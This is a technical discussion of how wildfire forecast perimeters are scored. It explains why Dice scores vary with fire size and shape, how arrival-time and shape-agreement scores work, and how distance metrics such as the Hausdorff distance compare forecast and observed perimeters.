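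Such a low threshold would produce over-prediction even from a well-calibrated ensemble, so the grassland result is hard to interpret. The forest result is stronger evidence of a fault in the simulations, because the forest perimeters were too small even though the low threshold favoured large ones.

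## Why fires of different size and shape score differently for the same error

If a forecaster draws a perimeter 100 m too far out on every side, Dice is about 0.98 for a round fire of 10,000 hectares and about 0.65 for a narrow strip of 100 hectares. The scores differ because the strip has far more perimeter relative to its area.

### The perimeter-to-area rule

Let A be the observed area, L the length of its perimeter and d the distance by which the forecast edge lies too far out. The error adds a band of false alarms around the fire, with an area of about d × L. There are no misses, so the hits equal A:

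Dice ≈ 2A/(2A + dL)

1 − Dice ≈ dL/(2A + dL)

If the band is small compared with the fire, dL adds little to the bottom of the second fraction, which leaves:

**1 − Dice ≈ dL/(2A)**

The rule also holds for a small inward error, or for an edge that strays to both sides by an average of d. Over-predicting and under-predicting by the same distance score differently only when the error is a sizeable fraction of the fire's size, as in the earlier radius example.

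For a round fire, L/A is 2 divided by the radius, so the loss is roughly the edge error divided by the radius. If a fire of any shape grows to 100 times its area without changing shape, its perimeter becomes 10 times as long, and the same edge error lowers the score a tenth as much.

These are the exact scores for a perimeter 100 m too wide:

| Observed fire | Perimeter | False alarms | FAR | Dice |
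|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, 10 ha | 1.1 km | 14 ha | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Round, 100 ha | 3.5 km | 39 ha | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Round, 1,000 ha | 11.2 km | 115 ha | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Round, 10,000 ha | 35.4 km | 358 ha | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Strip of 5 km by 200 m, 100 ha | 10.4 km | 107 ha | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The forecast for the largest fire has 25 times the false alarms of the forecast for the smallest, and by far the better score.

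For the strip, the short rule gives a loss of 0.52, but the true loss is 0.35. The band of false alarms is larger than the fire, so the analyst should use the longer formula, which gives 0.34. An error in the other direction lowers the score more. A forecast perimeter drawn 100 m inside the true one scores 0.81 for the round 100-hectare fire, but for the strip the same error leaves no forecast area and scores 0.

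Scoring only the growth removes most of the advantage of size. The starting perimeter is known, so the error lies along the new front. For an edge error d, the error area is roughly the length of the front times d, and the growth area is roughly the same length times w, the distance the front advanced. The length cancels, so Dice falls by about d/(2w). If a 100-hectare fire and a 10,000-hectare fire both advance 500 m on every side, and both forecasts put the new edge 100 m too far out, whole-fire Dice is 0.91 for the small fire and 0.98 for the large one, but growth-only Dice is 0.88 and 0.90. The growth score still depends on how far the front moved, so the same edge error will give a lower score over a quiet night than over a windy afternoon.

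### Wind-driven runs and fingers

Strong wind stretches a fire, and the extra perimeter modestly lowers its score. Cruz and Alexander (2013), in *Uncertainty associated with model predictions of surface and crown fire rates of spread*, show a grass fire near Yass in New South Wales that burnt in winds averaging about 50 km/h, and describe such fires as typically very elongated ellipses. If the forecast edge is 100 m too far out all the way round, a circular 100-hectare fire scores 0.84, an ellipse of the same area four times as long as it is wide scores 0.80, and one eight times as long as it is wide scores 0.75.

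Errors of direction lower an elongated fire's score much more. If a forecast for the 5 km strip starts in the right place but points three degrees to one side, its far end is about 260 m from the true one, more than the fire's width, and Dice is about 0.38. A forecast that points the right way but stops 500 m short scores 0.95. A wind direction forecast accurate to within three degrees would normally count as excellent, so a low Dice on a narrow run may be a poor measure of the quality of the simulator or its inputs.

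Fingers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a 1,000-hectare fire has a round body of 800 hectares and four fingers, each 2.5 km long and 200 m wide. The fingers make up a fifth of the area and about 70% of the perimeter. A forecast that puts every finger in the right place but draws the whole edge 100 m too wide has a Dice coefficient of 0.87. A forecast that matches the body perfectly but leaves out all four fingers gets 0.89. Most incident commanders would surely prefer the first forecast, despite its lower score.

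Dice can't distinguish these kinds of error because it only counts area. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this for medical images with five predictions that have very different shapes but the same Dice.

### Ragged edges and coarse grids

Real fire perimeters are irregular, so their measured length depends on the length of the measuring step. McAlpine and Wotton (1993), in *The Use of Fractal Dimension to Improve Wildland Fire Perimeter Predictions*, analysed 14 forest fires and found a consistent fractal dimension of 1.15. A smooth line has a dimension of 1, and with a higher dimension the measured length grows faster as the step gets shorter. At 1.15, a step ten times as long makes the measured length 29% shorter.

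Some fires are more ragged than that. *Percolation in real Wildfires* examined satellite images of three burn scars, whose accessible perimeters had a fractal dimension of about 1.3, according to *A review of wildland fire spread modelling, 1990-present 3* (2007). At that dimension, measuring the perimeter in steps ten times as long halves the measured length.

The perimeter in the perimeter-to-area rule should be measured in steps about as long as the edge error. A forecast edge 100 m too far out fills a 50 m wide notch from both sides at once, so counting the full length of the notch's sides would overestimate the false alarms.

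Ragged perimeters also reduce the scoring advantage of large fires. If the perimeter has a fractal dimension of 1.15 and the measuring step is fixed, a fire with 100 times the area has about 14 times the perimeter, compared with 10 times for a smooth outline. The same edge error therefore lowers the larger fire's score by about a seventh as much as the smaller fire's, rather than a tenth.

A smooth forecast will score less than perfectly against a ragged fire even if its size, position and direction are right. McAlpine and Wotton wrote that fire managers used simple ellipses to predict the perimeter of a fire starting from a single point. If the true edge of a round 100-hectare fire lies an average of 50 m inside or outside the edge of such a forecast, Dice is about 0.91. The same average distance on a 10,000-hectare fire gives a Dice of 0.99.

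A coarse grid smooths the fire's edge and shortens it, as a long measuring step does. (Counting cell sides is a poor way to measure the perimeter because it makes a round fire's edge about 27% too long, however small the cells are.) The effect on the score is less predictable. If a forecast places the 200 m strip 100 m too far to one side, half the forecast overlaps the fire on a fine grid, and Dice is 0.50. On a grid of 375 m cells, if the analyst marks every cell the fire touched, both strips may fall in the same column, which gives a Dice of 1. If the forecast strip crosses into the next column, Dice is 0.67. If the analyst marks only cells that were at least half burnt, a strip that crosses between columns can disappear, and Dice drops to 0.

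Hooker, Dance and colleagues compare a forecast flood edge with an observed one on two grids in *Spatial scale evaluation of forecast flood inundation maps with SAR data*. The critical success index (Jaccard) is 0.40 with 50 m cells and 0.12 with 25 m cells, equivalent to Dice scores of 0.57 and 0.21. This is an extreme case because an edge is the thinnest possible strip. Their "FAR" is the false alarm rate, which falls from 0.27 on the coarser grid to 0.18 on the finer one. The false alarm ratio works out at about 0.43 and 0.75 respectively, so it gets worse on the finer grid.

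Hooker, Dance and colleagues (2022) explain in *Spatial scale evaluation of forecast flood inundation maps* that a fine-grid forecast can be closer to the truth in metres and still score worse, because a slightly displaced edge produces both misses and false alarms. They conclude that comparing scores from different grid sizes is not meaningful. For fires, an analyst can avoid the problem by putting all the forecasts and the observation on one grid before scoring.

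### Evidence from simulated fires

Low Dice scores were more common for small target fires when Shaddy and colleagues tested their fast imitation of the simulator WRF-SFIRE. They ran 1,200 three-hour forecasts, each on a 3.2 km square of 25 m cells, and most scored between 0.8 and 0.9. The model still predicted roughly the right amount of growth for the small fires with low scores. Shaddy and colleagues attribute those scores to the effect of minor discrepancies on small areas.

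The arithmetic supports them. A cell 100 m wide covers one hectare, so the first table also shows how much an edge error of one cell lowers the score on any grid. A round patch of 10 cells would score 0.58, one of 100 cells 0.84 and one of 1,000 cells 0.95. However, the study didn't measure how far the forecast edges were from the true ones, so the small fires might also have been harder to predict.

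The 1,200 cases also come from only 12 simulated fires. The team took 100 samples from each fire by rotating the map and changing the starting time, so a few unusual fires could have a large effect on the pattern. The team left out fires that were too small to be representative or too large for the simulated area. A test set with more very small fires would probably have had more low scores.

The team then ran 24-hour forecasts of the same 12 fires:

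| Starting point | Dice | POD | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Perimeter at 12 hours | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

Like the three-hour scores, these measure agreement with WRF-SFIRE, not with real fires. Starting from a perimeter changed the balance of errors. The area bias was roughly 0.91 in the first row and 1.12 in the second.

The higher Dice in the second row may be partly due to fire size. Those fires had 36 hours to grow by the end of the forecast, compared with 24 hours in the first row. By the perimeter-to-area rule, an edge error that lowers a fire's Dice by 0.13 would lower it by only 0.10 for a fire with 1.7 times the area.

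### Evidence from floods

Flood modellers have studied the size effect more directly. *Problems with binary pattern measures for flood model evaluation* (Stephens, Schumann and Bates, 2013) uses theoretical examples to show that the same error in water level scores better on a larger flood. The researchers also found that the critical success index favours correct predictions in flatter areas, in addition to the over-prediction mentioned earlier.

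If the predicted water level is 25 cm too high, the flood edge moves only 2.5 m on a slope of 1 in 10, but 250 m on a slope of 1 in 1,000. Flat ground therefore produces nearly all the false alarms, so a modeller who wants a better score will concentrate on it.

Stephens and Bates (2015) saw this happen in *Assessing the reliability of probabilistic flood inundation model predictions*, when they calibrated a model of the 2009 flood at Cockermouth in north-west England. They ran it with 300 combinations of friction values for the river channel and floodplain. Comparing water levels led them to a floodplain friction of about 0.03, which is realistic for short pasture, but using the critical success index led to a much higher value.

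On the map, a high-friction run matched some flooded areas that a low-friction run had missed, but it did worse nearby. Stephens and Bates thought it had matched the flooded areas for the wrong reasons. The model's grid may have been too coarse to show the height of the river banks, or a bank may have failed, and extra friction made up for this by raising the water. They caution that their conclusion depends on an assumed difference between the two measures, which was small compared with the errors in the elevation data.

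Fast-burning fuel affects the score of a fire forecast much as flat ground affects the score of a flood forecast. If a front crosses grass at 5 km/h and forest at 0.5 km/h, a forecast that is half an hour early puts the edge 2.5 km too far out in the grass and 250 m too far out in the forest. Tuning a simulator on Dice would then mostly adjust how it models grassland. For floods, Stephens and colleagues suggest comparing water levels instead of flooded areas. The nearest equivalent for a fire is to compare arrival times.

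### When a relative score is the right one

*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to scoring medical images, describes the Jaccard index as over-penalising small structures when sizes vary widely. Whether the penalty is excessive for small fires depends on how errors grow with fire size. If they grow in proportion to the fire, a score based on proportions is appropriate. A simulation that spreads a round fire 20% too fast has a Dice of 0.82 whether the fire covers 100 hectares or 10,000, although the edge is 113 m out in one case and 1,128 m in the other. The two simulations should score the same because they overestimate the speed by the same percentage.

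Fire errors probably grow in this way. The distance a front travels is its speed multiplied by time, and researchers usually report errors in speed as percentages. Cruz and Alexander collected 49 tests of spread models, with 1,278 pairs of predicted and observed rates. About half the tests had mean errors between 51% and 75%, and those that used only wildfires had mean errors between 33% and 59%. Two of the models were no less accurate on wildfires that spread faster than any fire in their development data, so their errors in metres per minute must have grown with the speed.

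The Mediterranean results of Anastasiou and colleagues also suggest that edge errors are larger for larger fires. Dice barely changed across the smaller size classes and was far lower for the very largest fires. If edge errors had been constant in metres, Dice would have risen with fire size.

Some errors, though, stay the same size however large the fire is. In *Boundary IoU*, Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021) looked at photographs in which two people had independently outlined the same objects. The two people's outlines differed by a similar distance for a refrigerator and a wing, although the refrigerator was more than 100 times larger. The Jaccard index was 0.97 for the refrigerator and 0.81 for the wing. Fire mapping errors are similar, because the size of a satellite pixel doesn't depend on the size of the fire.

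The percentage error in speed may also change over time. Cruz and Alexander report that predictions are more accurate over 15 to 30 minutes than over one to three minutes, because gusts and lulls average out. Over many hours, the percentage error could rise again as the weather forecast becomes less accurate.

A real edge error therefore probably has a fixed part and a part that grows with the fire. Suppose a forecast spreads every fire 10% too far and the mapping adds another 50 m to the apparent error. A round 100-hectare fire scores 0.83 and a round 10,000-hectare fire scores 0.90, though the forecasts are equally skilful. The gap is much smaller than in the first table but still large enough to mislead someone comparing two models on different fires.

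### When distance in metres matters more

A relative score is useful for checking whether a simulator gets the speed of spread right, or for estimating how much smoke a fire will produce. It is much less useful to a crew or a town. A house 80 m outside the true perimeter is just as close to the flames whether the fire is large or small, and a crew choosing a road as a containment line needs to know whether the fire will reach it.

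A forecast of a large fire can have an excellent Dice score and still contain a dangerous error. A forecast of a 10,000-hectare fire could miss a run 9.5 km long and 1 km wide and still score 0.95 if the rest was perfect. Missing the same run on a 1,000-hectare fire would reduce the score to about 0.10. To find such errors, the analyst should measure the distance between the perimeters directly and look at the places where people or property are at risk.

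Hooker and colleagues found a related problem when developing flood models. Large areas of correctly predicted cells often hid the effect of improvements to the model, so they scored the flood edge separately. The edge score was more sensitive to changes in skill.

### Why a pass mark cannot be carried from one fire to another

An agency might decide to accept any forecast with a Dice of at least 0.80. The table shows how far out the edge could be, all the way round, before a forecast failed:

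| Observed fire | Edge error at a Dice of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| Strip of 5 km by 200 m, 100 ha | 47 m |
| Round, 100 ha | 127 m |
| Round, 1,000 ha | 401 m |
| Round, 10,000 ha | 1,268 m |

The tolerance for edge error is 27 times as large for the largest fire as for the strip. Raising the mark to 0.90 doesn't remove the bias, because a forecast for the round 10,000-hectare fire can still have ten times the edge error of one for the round 100-hectare fire (595 m against 60 m). Cheng and colleagues make the same point about images, where a stricter threshold leaves the bias in place and penalises small objects even more.

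A perfect forecast of a small fire can fall below a pass mark of 0.80 because of error in the observed outline. If that outline is half a VIIRS pixel too far out, a perfect forecast of a round 100-hectare fire has a Dice of 0.72. Reinke and colleagues show two people's outlines of the same small structure that differ only slightly at the edge and have a Dice of 0.7. No model could reliably reach 0.80 against observations like these. But a forecast of no growth passes on any fire whose area grows by less than half.

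Even when errors grow in proportion to the fire, the same percentage error in speed can pass or fail a fixed mark depending on the fire's shape. Cruz and Alexander propose that an error of up to 35% in the forward rate of spread is a reasonable standard. A round fire simulated 35% too fast in every direction scores 0.71, and one simulated 35% too slow scores 0.59, so both would fail. A wind-driven strip simulated with the correct width scores 0.85 if it is 35% too long and 0.79 if it is 35% too short, so both would pass.

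An agency that needs a minimum acceptable Dice score can set one for each fire. It first decides how much edge error it can tolerate, say 100 m. It then moves the observed perimeter outward by that distance and calculates Dice between the expanded and original outlines. For the fires in the first table, a 100 m tolerance gives minimum scores of 0.65 for the strip, 0.84 for the round 100-hectare fire and 0.98 for the round 10,000-hectare fire.

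A forecast that meets its pass mark has no more total error than a perimeter 100 m too wide, but the error may all be in one place. On the 10,000-hectare fire, a forecast that missed a 350-hectare run would still pass. The agency would need to limit the largest distance between the forecast and observed perimeters to catch that error.

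## Scoring when the fire arrived as well as where it burnt

Suppose a fire starts at noon and two forecasts exactly match the perimeter observed at 18:00, so both have a Dice coefficient of 1. The first forecast has the fire reaching a village at 14:00, and the second at 17:00. If the fire actually arrived at 14:00, anyone relying on the second forecast would have expected three more hours than they had.

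Three hours is a long time in an evacuation. *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior* (2026) classifies households as early if they leave within roughly 5 to 20 minutes, and as late if they leave after 30 minutes or wait for an official announcement.

### Averaging Dice over successive perimeters

The simplest way to account for timing is to calculate Dice at every observed perimeter and average the scores. Haley (2021) does this in *Assimilation of Satellite Active Fires Data*, and *Random Forest-Informed Cellular Automaton for Large-Scale Wildfire Spread Modelling* similarly reports a Jaccard index averaged over the days of the simulation, as well as the final value.

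Averaging the scores from several times can show a timing error that the final score misses, but not whether the forecast was early or late. Suppose aircraft map a fire 2, 4 and 6 hours after ignition. One forecast spreads the fire too slowly at first and another too fast, but both have the right perimeter at 6 hours. At each time, the smaller of the forecast and mapped areas lies inside the larger.

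| Time | Observed area | Slow forecast | Fast forecast | Dice for either forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 100 ha | 50 ha | 200 ha | 0.67 |
| 4 hours | 500 ha | 300 ha | 833 ha | 0.75 |
| 6 hours | 1,000 ha | 1,000 ha | 1,000 ha | 1.00 |

Both forecasts have an average Dice of 0.81, but their area biases differ at the first two times. The slow forecast's area bias rises from 0.5 to 0.6 to 1, while the fast forecast's falls from 2 to 1.67 to 1. An analyst who publishes an average should therefore also publish the Dice score and area bias at each time.

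Haley also measures the error in growth, noting that the Sørensen index doesn't show how well the timing fits. This "relative growth error" is the Euclidean norm of the errors in burnt area at successive times, divided by the Euclidean norm of the true areas. It is 0.18 for the slow forecast and 0.31 for the fast one, but it doesn't show the direction of the error either, whereas a plot of the two areas against time does. In one of Haley's plots, the modelled and real fires grew at about the same rate for four days, then the real fire grew explosively and the model didn't reproduce this.

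The average also depends on when the aircraft flew. If they mapped a fire three times in one afternoon and once the next night, the afternoon would get three-quarters of the weight. Weighting each perimeter by the time it represents would reduce this problem, but the fire's perimeter between flights would still be unknown.

### Arrival time agreement

Filippi and colleagues proposed two scores, arrival time agreement and shape agreement, that use the whole simulation, including the hours between observations. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

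Arrival time agreement compares the simulated arrival time at each place, T, with the observed arrival time, Tₒ. The exact time the fire reached a place is usually unknown, so Tₒ is the time of the earliest observed perimeter that contains it. The fire may have arrived much earlier than Tₒ.

Let tₒ be the time of the last observed perimeter and tₛ the time when the simulation ends, both counted from ignition. The score adds up three penalties:

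| Penalty | Where it applies | Hours charged at each place |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Ground that burnt in both | T − Tₒ, or 0 if the simulated fire came earlier |
| False alarm | Ground that burnt only in the simulation | tₒ − T, or 0 if it burnt after tₒ |
| Miss | Ground that burnt only in reality | tₛ − Tₒ |

Multiplying the hours by the area and adding up over the map gives a total in hectare-hours. The score compares this total with the area inside either final outline, H + M + F, multiplied by the longer of the two durations:

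**Arrival time agreement = 1 − (late + false alarm + miss) / [(H + M + F) × max(tₛ, tₒ)]**

*Evaluation of forest fire models on a large observation database* (Filippi, Mallet and Nader, 2014) gives the full formula. The miss penalty as printed becomes negative if the simulation ends before the observation, which would reward misses. An analyst should set the penalty to zero in that case.

Because Tₒ is only an upper limit on the arrival time, the score can understate timing errors. In the example above, suppose the fire reached a house after 3 hours. The 4-hour perimeter is the first to contain the house, so Tₒ is 4 hours. A forecast of 3 hours 50 minutes gets no penalty, though it is 50 minutes late, and a forecast of 5 hours is penalised for one hour instead of two. A forecast of 1 hour also gets no penalty, although the 2-hour perimeter shows that the house had not yet burnt.

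### Shape agreement

An observed perimeter also limits where the fire could have been at other times. The fire must have been inside that perimeter before the observation, and the burnt area must include all of it afterwards. Shape agreement penalises a simulation for breaking either condition.

With one observed perimeter, both penalties are familiar. Let FAR(t) and POD(t) be the scores of the simulated area at time t against the perimeter observed at tₒ. Then:

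**Shape agreement = 1 − (1/tₛ) × [∫ FAR(t) dt from 0 to tₒ + ∫ (1 − POD(t)) dt from tₒ to tₛ]**

Before tₒ, the score adds up the share of the simulated fire that lies outside the observed perimeter. After tₒ, it adds up the share of the observed fire that the simulation has not yet burnt. For example, suppose a six-hour simulation stays inside the observed perimeter for three hours, then has an average FAR of 0.1 in the fourth hour, 0.2 in the fifth and 0.3 in the sixth. The sum is 0.6, so shape agreement is 1 − 0.6/6 = 0.90.

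With several perimeters, the simulated fire should always cover the latest perimeter so far and stay inside the next one. Shape agreement can therefore penalise a fire that arrives too early at ground inside the final perimeter, which arrival time agreement cannot do. If the fires in the earlier table grow steadily between the mapped times, the scores are:

| Score | Slow forecast | Fast forecast |
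|---|---|---|
| Final Dice | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average Dice | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Arrival time agreement | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Shape agreement | 0.979 | 0.945 |

The fast forecast gets a perfect score for arrival time agreement, even though its predicted fire was twice the real size after two hours. The slow forecast scores higher on shape agreement.

### How both scores can miss an under-prediction

If the only observed perimeter is the final one and the simulation ends at the same time, neither arrival time agreement nor shape agreement penalises misses. The miss penalty in arrival time agreement is tₛ − Tₒ, which is zero, and the part of shape agreement that uses POD is calculated over an interval of zero length. A simulated fire that barely left its ignition point would therefore get a perfect score on both.

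The forecast from the start of the report had 800 hectares of hits, 200 of misses and 400 of false alarms. If the observation and the simulation both end at six hours, and the false alarms burnt two hours before the end on average, arrival time agreement is 1 − (400 × 2)/(1,400 × 6) = 0.90. If the forecast had instead had 500 hectares of hits and 500 of misses, Dice would fall from 0.73 to 0.53, but arrival time agreement would still be 0.90.

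Running the simulation past the time of the observation solves this. If the analyst continues both simulations to 12 hours and neither fire spreads any further, each missed hectare adds a six-hour penalty, and the scores become 0.88 and 0.77. But the penalty for a miss then depends on the end time the analyst chooses, so forecasts are comparable only if they use the same one.

Arrival time agreement can also be high for a very poor forecast. When Filippi and colleagues simulated a fire in completely the wrong place, Dice, Jaccard and shape agreement were all zero, while arrival time agreement was very low compared with normal cases but not zero. By the formula above, a complete miss still scores 0.83 if both fires have the same area and spread at a steady speed. An arrival time agreement of 0.90 is therefore not comparable to a Dice of 0.90.

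### Three tests on artificial fires

Filippi and colleagues built artificial fires to see whether their scores could detect differences in timing that the overlap scores miss.

In one test, the real fire spread as an ellipse and left an unburnt island. Two simulations wrongly burnt the island. One spread across it, while the other went round it and burnt it only at the end, which was closer to what the real fire did. Both simulations burnt the same final area, so their Sørensen (Dice), Jaccard and kappa scores were identical. The simulation that burnt the island late did better on both new scores.

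*Model evaluation based on a large observation data set*, a set of slides by Filippi, Mallet and Nader (2013), reports scores for what appears to be the same test. Dice was 0.981 for both simulations. Arrival time agreement was 0.985 for one and 0.998 for the other, and shape agreement was 0.973 and 0.997 respectively. If the island was the only error, it made up about 4% of the simulated area. Based on the arrival time scores, one simulation would then have burnt it with about 40% of the run left, on average, and the other with about 5% left. This large difference in timing changed arrival time agreement by only 0.013 because the island was so small.

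Another test compared two simulations that were identical up to the observation time, when both were behind the real fire. The team then let both continue until they had burnt the whole observed area, which one did quickly and the other slowly. Overlap scores could not distinguish them, because their burnt areas were the same at the observation time and at the end. The new scores were better for the simulation that caught up quickly.

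The team also scored one simulation twice, first against the final perimeter alone and then with an intermediate perimeter added. The extra perimeter showed that the simulated fire had spread too slowly at first, and both new scores fell. The overlap scores stayed the same because the team calculated them only against the final perimeter.

The last test is weaker evidence for the new scores than the other two, because calculating Dice at the intermediate perimeter would also have shown the slow start. The other two tests do show an advantage over averaging Dice scores across perimeters, because each had only one perimeter.

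### Four runs of the Lançon-Provence fire

Filippi and colleagues used the Lançon-Provence fire in southern France as a real case with several observed perimeters. The fire started at 09:40 and spread moderately until noon, then ran south in a strong north-westerly wind until about 16:30. Their four runs without firefighting used different vegetation settings.

| Run | Vegetation setting | Overlap scores | Arrival time agreement | Shape agreement |
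|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Most likely values | Tied for best | Second | Close second |
| B | Fuel half as high, slower spread | Tied for best | Third | Best |
| C | Dead fuel with twice the surface for its volume, much faster spread | Tied for best | Best | About level with D |
| D | Dead fuel with half the surface for its volume, fire confined to a downwind run | Worst | Worst, by a wide margin | About level with C |

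Runs A, B and C ended with the same burnt area. The new scores distinguished between them, but which run was best depended on the score used.

Run C was the only one that never under-predicted the burnt area in the south. It ranked first because arrival time agreement heavily penalises forecasts that burn ground late or not at all. Like the fast forecast in the earlier example, C spread the fire too quickly but lost no score for early arrival inside the final perimeter.

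C lost about as much shape agreement by over-predicting as D did by under-predicting. B narrowly beat A because B under-predicted in the south by slightly less than A over-predicted in the north.

Neither ranking is enough to decide which run was the best forecast. An agency mainly worried about late warnings might choose C, but it would first need to know how early C's fire arrived, which arrival time agreement doesn't measure. Someone who wanted an accurate rate of spread would have better reason to choose A or B. The two Suartone runs were also ranked differently, with the shorter run scoring higher on arrival time agreement and the longer run scoring higher on shape agreement.

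Filippi and colleagues recommend calculating at least one of the two scores whenever possible, and published a Python library for calculating them. They also accept that no single score can summarise a simulation's errors. Because the two scores treat early and late fires so differently, an analyst should report both, along with the Dice coefficient and area bias at each perimeter.

### When the start or end time is uncertain

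For many fires, the available records don't include the times needed to compute these scores. The perimeters used in *Fire-EnSF* (2025), for example, are snapshots from each fire's active period, not a full record from ignition to the end.

Filippi and colleagues tested four spread models on 80 fires in Corsica. They had a final perimeter for each fire but no duration, so they assumed 24 hours. They ended each simulation once it had burnt about as much ground as the real fire, or earlier if the simulated fire stopped spreading.

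Assuming a duration of 24 hours greatly increased the penalty for false alarms. Suppose a fire really lasted 5 hours, and the simulation burnt the wrong hillside 3 hours after ignition. With the true duration, the penalty for each hectare of that hillside is 2 hours out of a possible 5, or 40% of the maximum. With the assumed duration, it is 21 hours out of 24, or 88%.

Arrival time agreement therefore penalised over-prediction heavily in Corsica, whereas at Lançon it had penalised under-prediction. It also favoured a different model, the Rothermel model, which was less prone to over-prediction than the one favoured by the overlap scores, a version of the Balbi model that accounts for the depth and curvature of the fire front. Filippi and colleagues considered arrival time agreement less relevant than the other scores in this study because it needs a precise duration.

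They were more positive about shape agreement. Two of the models got their best shape agreement on the Santo Pietro di Tenda fire, although the final outlines didn't seem to match especially well. The team concluded that the way the fire developed must have contributed significantly to the score, but they had observed only the real fire's final perimeter, not its development. Since the simulations also ended before the assumed 24 hours, the high score may just mean that the simulated fires stayed mostly inside that perimeter.

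An uncertain ignition time causes a different error. If the real fire had been burning for an hour before anyone reported it, a simulation started at the reported time from a single point will be about an hour late everywhere, even if its rate of spread is perfect. An analyst can rerun the simulation with the earliest and latest plausible ignition times and publish the range of scores.

### Measuring the error in hours

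Arrival times are easier to score when the full history of the fire is known, as it is for a simulated fire. Haley divides the norm of the difference between the estimated and true arrival-time maps by the norm of the true map. Haley uses this relative error only on artificial fires, because the arrival times of real fires are generally unknown.

The relative error depends on how long the fire has been burning. An estimate that is 3 hours late everywhere has a relative error of 0.25 if the fire arrived around hour 12, but only 0.025 if it arrived around hour 120. For a warning, the two errors are equally serious. The average error in hours would be easier to interpret, especially if the analyst reports early and late arrivals separately.

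Shaddy and colleagues tested their fast model against complete arrival times from WRF-SFIRE. They mapped the absolute error in arrival time but summarised the model's accuracy with Dice, POD and FAR. They also tested whether the error was larger where the arrival time varied more across the model's 200 versions of a fire. The average correlation was 0.46 for fires simulated from ignition, so this variation can be used as a rough guide to where the timing is unreliable.

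In the three-hour tests, any cell that hadn't burnt by the end received the end time as its arrival time. A cell that would have burnt a minute later therefore had the same value as one that would never have burnt. An average error calculated from such maps would understate serious delays.

For real fires, researchers can sometimes check the ignition time. In their 2023 study of California fires, Shaddy and colleagues compared the ignition times estimated by their neural network and by the support vector machine with those reported by the state fire agency, CAL FIRE. They left out the Bobcat fire because CAL FIRE had not reported a time for it. The comparison measures timing directly, but only at the start of the fire.

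Fire reports sometimes also record when the front reached a road, a house or a ridge, as Filippi and colleagues point out. An analyst can subtract each recorded time from the forecast arrival time at the same place. A few places can't represent the whole fire, but knowing that the forecast was 40 minutes late at the road is more useful to an evacuation planner than a score of 0.98.

Another approach is to accept predictions that are slightly wrong in time. *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?* compared exact matching with a rule that allowed a limited error in time or place. With the same predictions, ClimaX ranked ninth of 11 models under exact matching and third under the tolerant rule. Because the rule tolerates both kinds of error, the change in rank doesn't show how good the model's timing was.

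Better observations would help more than another scoring formula. VIIRS observes a fire only a few times a day. The American GOES satellites stay above the same part of the Earth and observe it every five minutes, but their pixels are 2 to 4 km across, according to Shaddy and colleagues.

Europe's newest geostationary weather satellites may offer a better compromise. *Fire Behavior Monitoring using MeteoSat Third Generation, FCI-FireDyn algorithm* (2025) uses their infrared images to make an initial arrival-time map with 768 m cells. It takes the fire's arrival time in a cell as the moment when the brightness temperature peaks above 360 K (87 °C). Each cell covers about 59 hectares, so the peak may come after the front first enters it. The temperature thresholds also came from the three fires that the study examined. Anyone using such maps to score forecasts would first need to check them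 against known arrival times on other fires.

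## Measuring distance and direction between perimeters

If a forecast fire doesn't overlap the real one, Dice and POD are 0 and FAR is 1, whether the two are 1 km or 50 km apart. A slightly misplaced ignition point might cause the 1 km error, and a typing mistake in the coordinates might cause the 50 km error.

Dice also confuses errors of position with errors of size. Suppose a forecast of a round fire has the right size and shape but lies half a radius to one side. Its Dice coefficient is 0.685. A forecast with the right centre but 1.92 times the area has the same Dice. For a fire of 1,000 hectares, with a radius of 1,784 m, the two forecasts compare as follows:

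| Forecast | Dice | Area bias | Mean distance between perimeters | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, 892 m to one side | 0.685 | 1.00 | 560 m | 892 m |
| Right centre, 1.92 times too large | 0.685 | 1.92 | 688 m | 688 m |

Area bias distinguishes the two forecasts, as would POD and FAR or the two parts of the Area Difference Index, but none of these measures the error in metres. The metrics in the last two columns do, and they rank the forecasts in opposite order because one is the average error around the perimeter and the other is the largest error at any point.

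### Mean distance and Hausdorff distance

To find the mean distance between two perimeters, the analyst:

1. marks closely spaced points along both perimeters;
2. measures from each forecast point to the nearest point on the observed perimeter, and averages these distances;
3. measures from each observed point to the nearest point on the forecast perimeter, and averages these too;
4. takes the mean of the two averages.

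Funk (2026) defines "average surface distance" this way in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Wildfire Spread Prediction*. Measuring in both directions matters when the fire has a finger that the forecast lacks. Every point on the forecast perimeter may then be close to the real perimeter, even though the tip of the finger is kilometres from the forecast.

The Hausdorff distance is the largest single distance found in steps 2 and 3. If it is 500 m, no part of either perimeter is more than 500 m from the other.

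A fire confined to a narrow valley makes a convenient example, because its perimeter can be reduced to two ends. Suppose the real fire burnt from kilometre 2 to kilometre 6 of the valley, and the forecast fire from kilometre 3 to kilometre 8. One end is 1 km out and the other is 2 km out, whichever perimeter we start from. The mean distance is therefore 1.5 km and the Hausdorff distance is 2 km. (Dice is 0.67.)

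Suppose the forecast also contains a tiny spot fire at kilometre 18 that never happened. The spot is 12 km from the nearest real edge, so the Hausdorff distance rises from 2 km to 12 km, and it would stay at 12 km even if the rest of the forecast were perfect. The average distance from forecast to observation rises from 1.5 km to 5 km, while the average in the other direction stays at 1.5 km. Keeping the two averages separate shows that the extra error is a false alarm.

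The spot has too much influence on the mean here because it is one of only three forecast points. On an ordinary map it has less influence, but still enough to matter. If a forecast of the round 1,000-hectare fire is perfect except for a false one-hectare spot 10 km away, Dice is 0.9995, the mean distance is about 150 m and the Hausdorff distance is 10 km. If the forecast instead has no spot but places the whole edge 100 m too far out, Dice is lower, at 0.95, but both distances are better, at 100 m.

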